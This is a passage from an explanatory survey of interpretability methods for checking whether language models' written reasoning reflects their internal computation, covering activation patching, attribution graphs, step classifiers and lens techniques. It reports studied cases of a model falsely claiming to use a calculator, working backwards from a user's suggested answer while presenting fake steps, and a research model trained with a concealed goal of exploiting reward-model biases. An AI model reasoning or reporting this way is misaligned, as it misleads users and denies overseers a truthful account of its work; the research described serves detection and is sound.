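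One objection is that the test can't distinguish between algorithms that predict the same results. If c is 5 in every problem, a state that stores the final answer and one that stores s would both pass, because both would give 13 for a source of 6 + 2 + 5. The researcher can tell them apart by varying c, as in the example above.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. For example, the state might hold a and b separately, with a later layer adding them. Swapping the whole state would then replace 3 and 4 with 6 and 2, and the model would again answer 13, so this kind of swap can't show whether the model has already done the addition. The researcher would have to find a part of the state that holds a alone and swap only that part. This matters for claims about hidden reasoning because a state that contains only the inputs to a step is not evidence that the model has completed the step.

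Another objection is that the mapping from hidden states to variables can do the calculation itself if it is flexible enough. Researchers often train such a mapping because the variable s may occupy a direction or a more complicated pattern instead of a whole state. Suppose an early state holds only a, b and c. A mapping can convert these to a + b, b and c without losing information. In the target problem, these values are 7, 4 and 5. If the researcher changes the 7 to 8 and converts back, a changes from 3 to 4. The model then adds 4 + 4 + 5 and answers 13, as the proposal predicts, although it had not added anything at that layer.

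Allowing only linear mappings would not prevent this, because a + b is a linear function of a and b. A better check is to run the same search on the input embeddings, where the model can't yet have combined the numbers. If the test succeeds there too, it doesn't show where the addition happens. Researchers can also test the mapping on new problems and compare it with one trained on scrambled labels. These checks narrow the range of algorithms that fit but can't show that only one does.

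### Swapping sparse features

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched features instead of whole hidden states in two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct a hidden state from a few features in a large dictionary.

Each GSM8K problem appeared in two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other also contained three worked examples with step-by-step solutions. Chen and colleagues took the hidden state of the last prompt token at layer 2, swapped K features from the prompt with examples into the run without them, and rebuilt the state. They then measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

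Δ log P = log P_patched(answer) − log P_baseline(answer).

In the larger model, swapping in the features that differed most between the two runs raised the probability of the correct answer. With the larger of two dictionaries, the log-probability rose by more than 3.2 at K = 2, which would make the correct answer about 25 times as likely if the logarithms are natural. The reverse swap generally had little effect, although with the larger dictionary it gradually lowered the probability as K grew. In the 70-million-parameter model, results varied widely, and the swap often made the correct answer less likely.

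When Chen and colleagues chose K features at random as a baseline, the gains in the larger model were often bigger than with the features that differed most. In one of their examples, the model's confidence in the correct answer rises from 1.2 to 4.3. The selection method therefore found nothing special about the features it chose, and its gains are not evidence that those features carried the reasoning.

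Chen and colleagues take this to mean that useful information is spread over many moderately active features, but the rebuilding step could also explain it. A dictionary for the larger model has at least 10,000 features, and only a few are active in any one state. Twenty features chosen at random from all of them would mostly be inactive in both runs, so swapping them would change very little. But the autoencoder never rebuilds a state perfectly, and its errors alone could change the answer's probability. Rebuilding the state without swapping any features would measure this effect, but the study always swaps at least one.

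Another problem with comparing the two prompts is that Chen and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each, so feature 17 in one may not mean the same thing as feature 17 in the other. A swap is meaningful only if a single dictionary describes both states.

They conclude that step-by-step prompting makes the internal reasoning of large enough models more faithful. However, the hidden state came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning trace, so the experiment tested the effect of worked examples. The features were also hard to interpret. Even with worked examples, descriptions of the larger model's features predicted their activity with an average correlation of only 0.056.

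### Moving trace states into a direct answer

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used traces that the models had written. They took hidden states from the traces of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and patched them into runs where the model had to answer directly. They tried every token in the trace and about half of the layers, and let the model write up to 400 tokens after each patch. Mehrafarin and Konstas later extended the method to 25 tasks.

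| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a trace (%) | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| Accuracy with a direct answer (%) | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| Problems that at least one patch solved (%) | 99.5 | 99.7 |

The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the model had many chances to solve each problem. An average Llama trace has about 180 tokens, which gave it almost 3,000 attempts, and some will succeed by luck. A single patch succeeded a little over a quarter of the time. In one problem, a man buys birthday candles for two sons, one of them aged 12, and the correct answer is 12 dollars. A patch from the word "pack" at layer 3 made the model answer "12", which it could have copied from the son's age.

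To measure the effect of disturbing the model, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems on Llama and replaced each state with a random vector of the same size. The model still gave the correct answer in 20.7 per cent of cases. It did so more often when the vector was closer to the original state (67 per cent at a cosine similarity of 0.5). So the content of the state matters, but about a fifth of the successes don't depend on it.

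The patched state might carry part of the solution, or it might only make the model start reasoning. The outputs suggest that the second effect is large. Patched Llama runs were right 62.5 per cent of the time when they wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8 per cent when they gave just a number, little better than the 8.7 per cent without a patch. Patching in states from verbs succeeded much more often than patching in states from the numbers in calculations (41.8 against 13.2 per cent).

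States from the first quarter of the trace also worked best, although the model had done little of the calculation by then. When it had room to write, the model solved 71 to 80 per cent of the problems using states from the best single position and layer in that quarter. It solved at most 24 per cent using states from any single location in the later quarters. When the model was limited to fewer than 25 tokens, states from the last quarter worked best, but only after searching at least 50 locations. Late states may therefore contain answers, at locations that vary between traces.

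A random vector doesn't contain a signal to reason step by step, so using one as a control can't distinguish between these explanations. A state from another problem's trace would be a better control. If that state worked equally well, the patch would have transferred a way of responding but no information about the particular problem.

Patching also led the model to solve some problems that the original trace had got wrong, though fewer of these patches worked. One question asks how many days 720 grams of food will last three cats if each eats 60 grams twice a day. The original trace forgot to multiply by three and answered 6. After a patch from the word "need", the model wrote a new calculation and answered 2. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the hidden states of a failed trace can contain the solution. But the patched run also had access to the question, so the model may have solved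 the problem afresh. The patched state was enough for the model to reach the correct answer in the new run, but the original run evidently did not use it to do so.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used the same kind of patch to sort hidden states into recovering and failed ones, and from these they derived the directions that raised direct-answer accuracy. The information a direction carried seems to depend on the kind of task.

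For a true-or-false question, sorting states by whether they lead to the right answer is almost the same as sorting them by whether they lead to "true" or "false". A direction built this way can simply push the model towards the correct word. On Boolean Expressions, a set of true-or-false logic questions, the directions gave 100 per cent accuracy in both models, with responses of only two or three tokens. Directions built from the failed states gave 7 and 13 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These results are more consistent with directions that contain the answer than with directions that help the model work it out.

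On arithmetic, part of the effect was not specific to the question. A direction averaged over a whole task can't contain each question's answer. It didn't help overall, but it raised Llama's accuracy from 9 to 32 per cent on GSM8K and from 0 to 48 per cent on multistep arithmetic, and Qwen also improved on both. The averaged directions may have led the models to write out some steps. The individual directions did better still. With them, Llama reached 86 per cent on GSM8K, and its responses averaged 39 tokens and included short calculations.

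Mehrafarin and Konstas also separated the effect of the change's direction from that of its size. Accuracy stayed between 83 and 87 per cent when they scaled the inserted state to between half and four times its normal size. Rotating the original state only halfway towards the new direction gave 71 per cent for Llama and 67 per cent for Qwen. When they applied the full rotation at every generated token instead of once, accuracy fell to 6 per cent, so the model evidently needed its own later states to finish the calculation. Trying to predict the directions from the direct prompt alone, without the correct answers, gave no improvement.

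### When the intervention changes the computation

A model may react to an intervention by calculating its answer in a different way. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, tested this at Brown University with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model 256 additions of two three-digit numbers, with traces in a fixed format:

111 + 435 = 111 + 400 + 30 + 5. Adding in steps, 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, and 541 + 5 = 546.

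They treated the trace as a proposed algorithm in which each written number is a variable that depends on earlier ones. This avoids the problem of flexible mappings, since the text fixes where each variable is. If the model follows its trace, changing the second 511 to 611 should make it write 641 next.

It did so in only 21.1 per cent of cases. The average across all the steps tested was 39.3 per cent. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number only about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one. By the usual interpretation, much of the trace had little effect on what followed.

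Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after the change and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3 per cent, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 3.3 per cent, it followed the error to a wrong answer, and in 13.3 per cent it calculated with the wrong number but still gave the correct answer. In the remaining 10 per cent, it adjusted the calculation to fit the error, for example by continuing 252 + 175 as "252 + 500 - 325" after an inserted 500. That line is correct arithmetic, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would accept it. The 60 continuations came from only five sums. A language model labelled 66.6 per cent of all 3,072 continuations as corrections.

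Kang and colleagues suspected that the model relied on its trace in ordinary runs but stopped when it detected an error. To test this, they patched the altered number's hidden state at one layer at a time. Patches between layers 5 and 19 mostly led the model to write the altered result, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original result unchanged. They conclude that the model checks for inconsistencies in its early layers, and that a patch in the middle layers comes too late for that check.

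They also recorded the attention weights from 20 other additions with no errors and forced the model to use those weights while it read an altered step. The model then wrote the altered result 73.3 per cent of the time, against 21.1 per cent when it computed its own weights. When they instead used weights from 20 additions that also contained an altered number, as a control, the rate was 14.7 per cent. The increase therefore did not come simply from fixing the weights.

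A simpler experiment in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. The original edit changed only one of two copies of 511, which made the trace contradict itself. Changing only the first copy produced the altered result in 9.4 per cent of cases, changing only the second did so in 21.1 per cent, and changing both did so in 100 per cent. Similarly, changing only the last written copy of the sum had no effect on the final answer, but changing the last two copies altered it 99.2 per cent of the time. The model followed the written numbers when they agreed and relied on the original question when they didn't.

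These results concern simple sums, and the experiment with fixed attention worked much less clearly for some other steps. Fixing attention at the first addition often made the model write random numbers, and at one copying step both sets of recorded weights reduced the effect of the altered number. Kang and colleagues also looked for an internal signal of doubt. Subtracting a direction associated with backtracking raised the rate for the second addition from 21.1 to 56.6 per cent, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. But the backtracking direction was almost unrelated to the average difference between altered and unaltered states, so they call the result inconclusive.

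The researchers needed other interventions to detect this problem, so their findings do not make interventions useless. They suggest measuring an intervention's side effects separately and extending causal abstraction to include the effect of the measurement. Experimenters editing a written trace can also change every copy of a number, so that the model has no contradiction to detect. Without such precautions, an edit can make a model look less dependent on its trace than it normally is. This may partly explain why errors in GSM8K traces so rarely misled Gemma in Jia and Mu's experiment.

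## Tracing a computation through the model's circuits

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a particular computation. Activation patching tests a hidden state that a researcher has already chosen, whereas circuit tracing starts from a token the model is about to write and works back to the features that promoted it, then to the features that activated those. The result is an attribution graph, which shows the influences on one output for one prompt. In the triangle problem, a graph for the answer "30" might contain a route from the two legs through a feature for 13, or a route from a note in the prompt that already gave the total. The model could write the same steps in both cases.

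### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers use the method at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The researchers first replace the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which are easier to interpret. A transcoder uses a few features to imitate what a block does to its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state.

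In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can add to the output of the blocks at that layer and all later ones. If x(l) is the hidden state that enters the block at layer l, the feature activations a(l) and the imitated output ŷ(l) are

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) · a(1) + … + D(l→l) · a(l).

E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises errors in ŷ and also penalises active features, so only about a hundred are active at each token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features in total.

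In an 18-layer test model, replacing all the feed-forward blocks with their imitations left the most likely next token unchanged in only about half of cases. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. To correct the errors for the prompt under study, the researchers add an error node for each block, equal to the difference between the block's real output and the imitation's. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but it may reach it in a different way.

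With the attention weights fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum, so the researchers can divide up the credit exactly. The influence of a source feature s on a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature. A "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and an error node contributes −0.4. The "say Austin" feature then receives 2.4 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 3.5, and "Texas" gets the credit for 2.4 of it.

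Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. An algorithm prunes those with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains 20 per cent less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes remain, so researchers group them by hand according to their role on that prompt. In one graph, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter, D, mattered for that prompt, so they were grouped together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough.

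The grouped graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in that model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Some agreement is guaranteed, because their technique holds part of the computation fixed up to a chosen layer, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

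The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it name things that were not capitals.

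The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and collected the features for California. When they replaced the "Texas" features in the original prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento". This comes close to Eftekharizadeh's standard for causal use, because the answer changed to the one the inserted information implied. Swaps also worked for some places that are not US states, but required a stronger intervention. The experiment is good evidence that the model used an unwritten intermediate step, although it may not have depended on that step alone, given the direct route.

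### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers differently from the way schools teach it. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found several routes running in parallel. In the route for the last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a memorised fact, that such a sum ends in 5. Other routes estimated the size of the sum with varying precision, and one of them led to a feature for "near 92". Together these are enough to determine the answer, since 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

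Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left most of the size estimate intact. The model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The evidence that the two routes are separate is stronger than the evidence for any account of how they combine.

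Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The part about the ones is roughly right, but the carrying does not match the graph. The researchers also traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the change in prompt format doesn't explain the mismatch. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. Because the explanation came after the answer, it could not have helped produce the 95.

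### Working backwards from a planted answer

In three more cases, the model wrote out steps before giving its answer. In the first, it had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer calculation. The graph included a path through the square root of 64, which matches the written steps, so Lindsey and colleagues call those steps faithful.

In the second example, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it didn't have one, and gave a number. The researchers found no calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. The text alone shows that the claim about the calculator is false, but the evidence that no calculation took place is weaker, because the method is incomplete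 and may have missed something. The model might, for instance, have used general knowledge of which cosine values are common.

The third case used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. After computing the cosine, the model would have to multiply it by 5. In the graph, features for the 4 in the prompt and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and the model wrote 0.8 as the cosine. It had worked backwards from the user's answer to a value that would produce it, then presented that value as the result of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

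A reader who checked the arithmetic might not notice that the model didn't calculate the cosine, because with the angle in radians it is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. The evidence comes from two experiments. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the planted answer, the model consistently wrote steps that ended at the new one. In the square-root problem, the model always took the root of 64 to be 8 whatever the planted answer was, despite some second-guessing.

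A hint test on the text, such as changing the planted answer, can show that the hint determined the result. The graph also shows where the hint entered the calculation (at the cosine) and by what operation (division by 5), and the suppression experiments supported both findings.

A model can work backwards without being dishonest. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a second line rhyming with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it had written any of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made it write a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, inserting a planned word at that point made the model end the line with it 70 per cent of the time. As in the cosine case, the model chose earlier words to suit a later one, but in the poems it was not claiming to show how it reached the ending.

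### Unread parts of the graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the researchers say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a model's computation the method can explain. The three cosine and square-root cases also don't provide an estimate of how often the model reasons honestly or backwards.

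Some gaps come from how the graph is built. An error node has no incoming connections, so a researcher can't trace an important route back past one. Because attention weights are held fixed, the graph can show the information that a head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token. In the cosine case, this leaves out why the model attended to the user's answer. When the same team traced how the model finds the opposite of "small", one crucial interaction seemed to work by changing where heads attended, which the graph could not capture. The graphs also contain only active features, so they can't explain why a feature that should have been active was not.

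The team had a clear idea of what it would find in the cosine prompts, which made its task easier than an open-ended audit. It had the same advantage when it studied a model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal. That model tried to satisfy the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and had been penalised in training for mentioning them. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as conversations, but in only one when they were not. One supposed bias favoured poems with an extra verse about the task itself. Training had never directly taught the model to add such a verse. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability that it would do so from about 48 to 12 per cent.

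Another supposed bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and in this case training had directly taught the model to include it. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came from general cooking features rather than the bias-related ones. The hidden goal therefore didn't explain all the effects of the training. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem, that would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

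Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs for models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library for making them, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, hosts replications and extensions by several research groups. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which also accepts images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained person can usually get the overall picture of a graph in one to two hours. Checking a long reasoning trace by hand is impractical because it would need many graphs.

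### Classifying steps by their graphs

A classifier can read the graphs instead. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained one to predict whether a written step is correct. (This is a group at Meta, separate from the Zhao and colleagues who devised the true-thinking score.) They call the method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, or CRV, and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

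1. Replace each feed-forward block with its own transcoder, which has 131,072 features and keeps at most 128 active at a time.
2. Build an attribution graph for the last token of each written step.
3. Prune the graph to the parts that account for, say, 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and summarise it in a fixed list of measurements.
4. Give these to a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees.

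The measurements fall into three groups. Overall statistics include the number of active features and how uncertain the model is about the next token. Node statistics describe how strongly the features activate, how much influence they have and how they are spread across the layers. The rest describe the graph's shape, including how densely connected it is, whether a few nodes act as hubs, and the length of the shortest route from the prompt to the output. The classifier doesn't receive the meaning of any feature.

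Zhao and colleagues created two artificial datasets, one of true-or-false expressions and one of arithmetic expressions, of 3 to 10 operations, and added the school maths problems of GSM8K. For the artificial problems, they kept a label only if a larger language model and an automatic check of the expression's value agreed. For GSM8K, they used only the larger model's labels. They discarded everything after the first incorrect step in each trace, because people often disagreed about whether a valid calculation from a wrong number counts as correct.

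The table compares CRV with the best of five methods that use the model's output probabilities and the best of five that use its hidden states. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Incorrect steps (%) | Best from output | Best from hidden states | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 6.6 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

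CRV did best on every dataset, but errors are so rare that it would raise many false alarms even on arithmetic. To catch 95 per cent of the incorrect arithmetic steps, it has to flag 37 per cent of the correct ones. Among 10,000 steps, 120 of them incorrect, it would catch 114 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. On GSM8K, it would have to flag 80 per cent of the correct steps to catch the same share of errors. Zhao and colleagues say CRV takes too much computation for routine use and present it as a scientific instrument.

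The comparison with hidden-state probes may overstate CRV's advantage. On two of the datasets, the linear probes worked best at the embedding layer, before the model had done any computation, which suggests that they found little of use in later layers. Zhang and colleagues had more success with hidden-state probes, although their probes predicted whether answers were correct, not single steps. A step's position or length may also affect some graph measurements, but none of the ten baselines used only these features. Zhao and colleagues did check for the effect of difficulty on the arithmetic problems, and CRV kept its lead among problems with the same number of operations.

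They describe the measurements as a structural fingerprint of a faulty computation, but two of their experiments make this less certain. In the first, they removed one group of measurements at a time on arithmetic. Removing the graph's shape mattered least, lowering the score only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the node statistics lowered it to 0.88. In the second, they built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step under test. The score fell to 0.86 on arithmetic but stayed at 0.70 on GSM8K. A graph from that point can't record how the model carried out the step, so on GSM8K the classifier may be detecting that an error is likely rather than the error itself.

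The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks:

| Trained on | Tested on true or false | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns. The results could also be explained by the classifier having learned how each dataset's text is laid out. Either way, a user would need labelled errors from the task they want to check.

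In two cases, the researchers used a graph to correct an error. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the remaining 7, and reached 105. CRV flagged this step, and the researchers traced the signal to a highly active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7 and got the correct answer, 147. In the other case, they strengthened a feature that was not active enough.

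These repairs are evidence that the chosen features influenced which operation the model wrote next, but they don't establish why it chose the wrong one. Little computation follows the last layer, so suppressing a multiplication feature there may just make the word "Multiply" less likely, leaving "Add" as the next best option. Zhao and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

### Incorrect steps and unfaithful steps

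CRV was trained on labels for correctness, so it did not learn to detect unfaithful reasoning as such. In the triangle problem, it should flag a hypotenuse of 14 even if the model used that number. A perfect correctness detector would accept valid geometry that ends in a copied total of 30. In the cosine problem, a judge that allowed rounding would have to label the 0.8 correct.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and trains a classifier on labels for faithfulness. Its method, CIE-Scorer, traces only a few tokens in each sentence, chosen because the model was uncertain there and changing them alters what follows. A small network turns each sentence's graph into a list of numbers. The method then compares the sequence of these lists with the hidden states for the same sentences,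 and treats a large distance as a sign of unfaithfulness.

CIE-Scorer classified 69 to 78 per cent of traces correctly on four datasets. Shen and colleagues also retrained CRV on the faithfulness labels. CRV ran out of memory on two of the datasets and scored 68 and 63 per cent on the other two, where CIE-Scorer scored 78 and 77. These results suggest that graphs contain some information related to the labels.

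It is less clear that the distance measures a mismatch between the text and the computation. Training moves the two representations together for traces labelled faithful and apart for traces labelled unfaithful, so the distance partly reflects the labels. The representation of the text also consists of hidden states, which contain more than the meaning of the words. The labels come from people who judged traces by signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer already chosen, without an independent record of what the model computed. In the cosine case, Lindsey and colleagues could test their verdict by changing the planted answer and suppressing the features involved. A classifier's score needs similar tests before it can support a claim about an individual trace.

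### What reasoning training changes

Circuit methods can also isolate what a model gained from being trained to reason. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces from its larger R1 model. Instead of imitating a whole feed-forward block, their transcoder T learns only the difference that this training made:

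base block(x) + T(x) ≈ reasoning block(x).

Each of the 28 layers has 8,192 features of this kind. The rest of the network, including attention, comes from the reasoning model. Without the adapters, this hybrid's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5 per cent of the time, and the hybrid showed little sign of extended reasoning. The adapters reduced that rate to between 9.2 and 13.6 per cent. They also reproduced the reasoning model's long responses and typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of its gains in accuracy. Changes to attention alone therefore don't explain the new behaviour, though they may still be necessary for it.

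A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 adapter features by the text that activated them. About 48 per cent resembled general language features, 37 per cent responded to technical content, and only 8.6 per cent seemed specific to reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that the training may have added more subject knowledge than reasoning mechanisms, but they call the count a rough proxy. Even a few features can have a large effect, as their study of the word "Wait" illustrates.

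Researchers gave the model a competition problem that asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7, which equals 9(b + 7) − 56. So b + 7 must divide 56, which means b is 21 or 49. After about 1,100 tokens, the model correctly wrote that the sum is 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait".

The graph for "Wait" contained no meaningful influence from the 70 and no adapter features for checking or uncertainty, although a reader would naturally take the word as a sign that the model doubted its answer. The main influence came from features that promote words of hesitation, which received input from features that respond only to formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. Earlier uses of "Wait" in the trace also contributed, which suggests that the model was partly repeating a pattern. Graphs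 for other hesitations looked similar.

The researchers then used fixed rules to identify all the features of these two types, 5,623 in total or about 2.4 per cent of the adapter. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Adding only these features to the hybrid raised the frequency from near zero to 8.2. The frequency was 0.2 with the formatting features alone and 1.5 with the hesitation features alone, so the two types seem to work together. Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had smaller effects. The researchers had selected the hesitation features for promoting words such as "wait", so removing them was likely to make the word rarer. The role of the formatting features and the experiment with the hybrid are more informative.

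Removing the features left accuracy unchanged on three of four test sets and cut responses to less than half their length. On the hardest set, the AIME 2025 competition problems, accuracy fell from 26 to 20 per cent. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its responses and slightly reduced its accuracy. Most of the hesitation was evidently unnecessary for these answers, although the drop on AIME suggests that it sometimes gives the model a useful second attempt.

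The graph doesn't rule out uncertainty elsewhere in the model. It includes only what training added to the feed-forward blocks, not the computation of the original model. Much of the input to the hesitation features came through the original model, which could have represented uncertainty that no adapter feature captures. The model was also trained on another model's traces, so it may have picked up "Wait" as a stylistic habit. In the much larger models that Boppana and colleagues studied, hesitation had at least some connection with uncertainty.

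## Turning hidden states into words

Before researchers can read an attribution graph, they have to train a transcoder and work out what its features stand for. But the model already has an output step that turns hidden states into words after the last layer, and several methods apply a version of it to earlier layers. In the triangle problem, such a method might show "thirteen" while the model is still writing that the hypotenuse is missing.

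### The logit lens

To score the tokens, the model rescales its final hidden state and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights, W. The logit lens does the same to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where norm is the rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". From layer 15 the top tokens are vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

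The model may have identified the animal before "spider" appears in the logit lens's output. Layers change how the hidden state encodes information as well as adding to it, so an earlier layer may represent "spider" in a direction that the output weights don't map to that word. In that case, the logit lens returns fragments of words or noise.

The tuned lens is meant to fix this by training a correction for each layer, so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. This makes it good at predicting the answer, but it tends to hide the intermediate steps. On one prompt, a model had to identify the planet Mars before it could answer "red", and the tuned lens showed "red" from just over a third of the way through the layers.

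### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how changing an early hidden state affects the final one.

Suppose a researcher changes the hidden state at layer l and token t by a small amount δ. The later layers carry this change forward to the final state at token t and, through attention, to the final states at later tokens. If the change is small enough, its effect at a token t′ is nearly proportional to it:

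change in h_final(t′) ≈ J · δ.

J is a Jacobian, a table in which each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes with one number in the early state.

The Jacobian for a single prompt depends heavily on what the model is doing there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over the starting tokens t, over t′ (the same token and all later ones) and over 1,000 passages of general text, each 128 tokens long:

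J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l, t).

They then insert this table into the logit lens:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) · h)).

To see why the averaging matters, suppose a researcher strengthens the direction that stands for a spider in three texts. The score for "8" rises by 3 only in the text that asks about legs, and the score for "silk" rises by 3 only in the text that asks about webs. The score for "spider" rises by 2 in all three, because each might go on to name the animal. The average increases are 1 for "8", 1 for "silk" and 2 for "spider". The average is highest for the concept rather than for its consequence in any one text, so the lens can reveal an intermediate step without skipping to the answer.

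Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is v · h, where v is that token's row in the table W · J(l). This has the same form as a linear probe, but it requires no labeled examples. Each v is also a direction in the hidden states that an experimenter can strengthen, remove or replace.

On the Gemma prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed anything similar. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and larger on tasks such as rhyming. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since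 the output is already visible.

Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some from the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They number the layers from 0 to 100, so layer 50 is halfway through the model. Readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the readouts often contain concepts relevant to the task, and in the last few layers they switch to the word the model is about to write.

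### The J-space

The vocabulary contains more tokens than a hidden state contains numbers. Mixing enough word directions could therefore reproduce any hidden state at all, and such a mixture would say nothing about what the state represents. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time:

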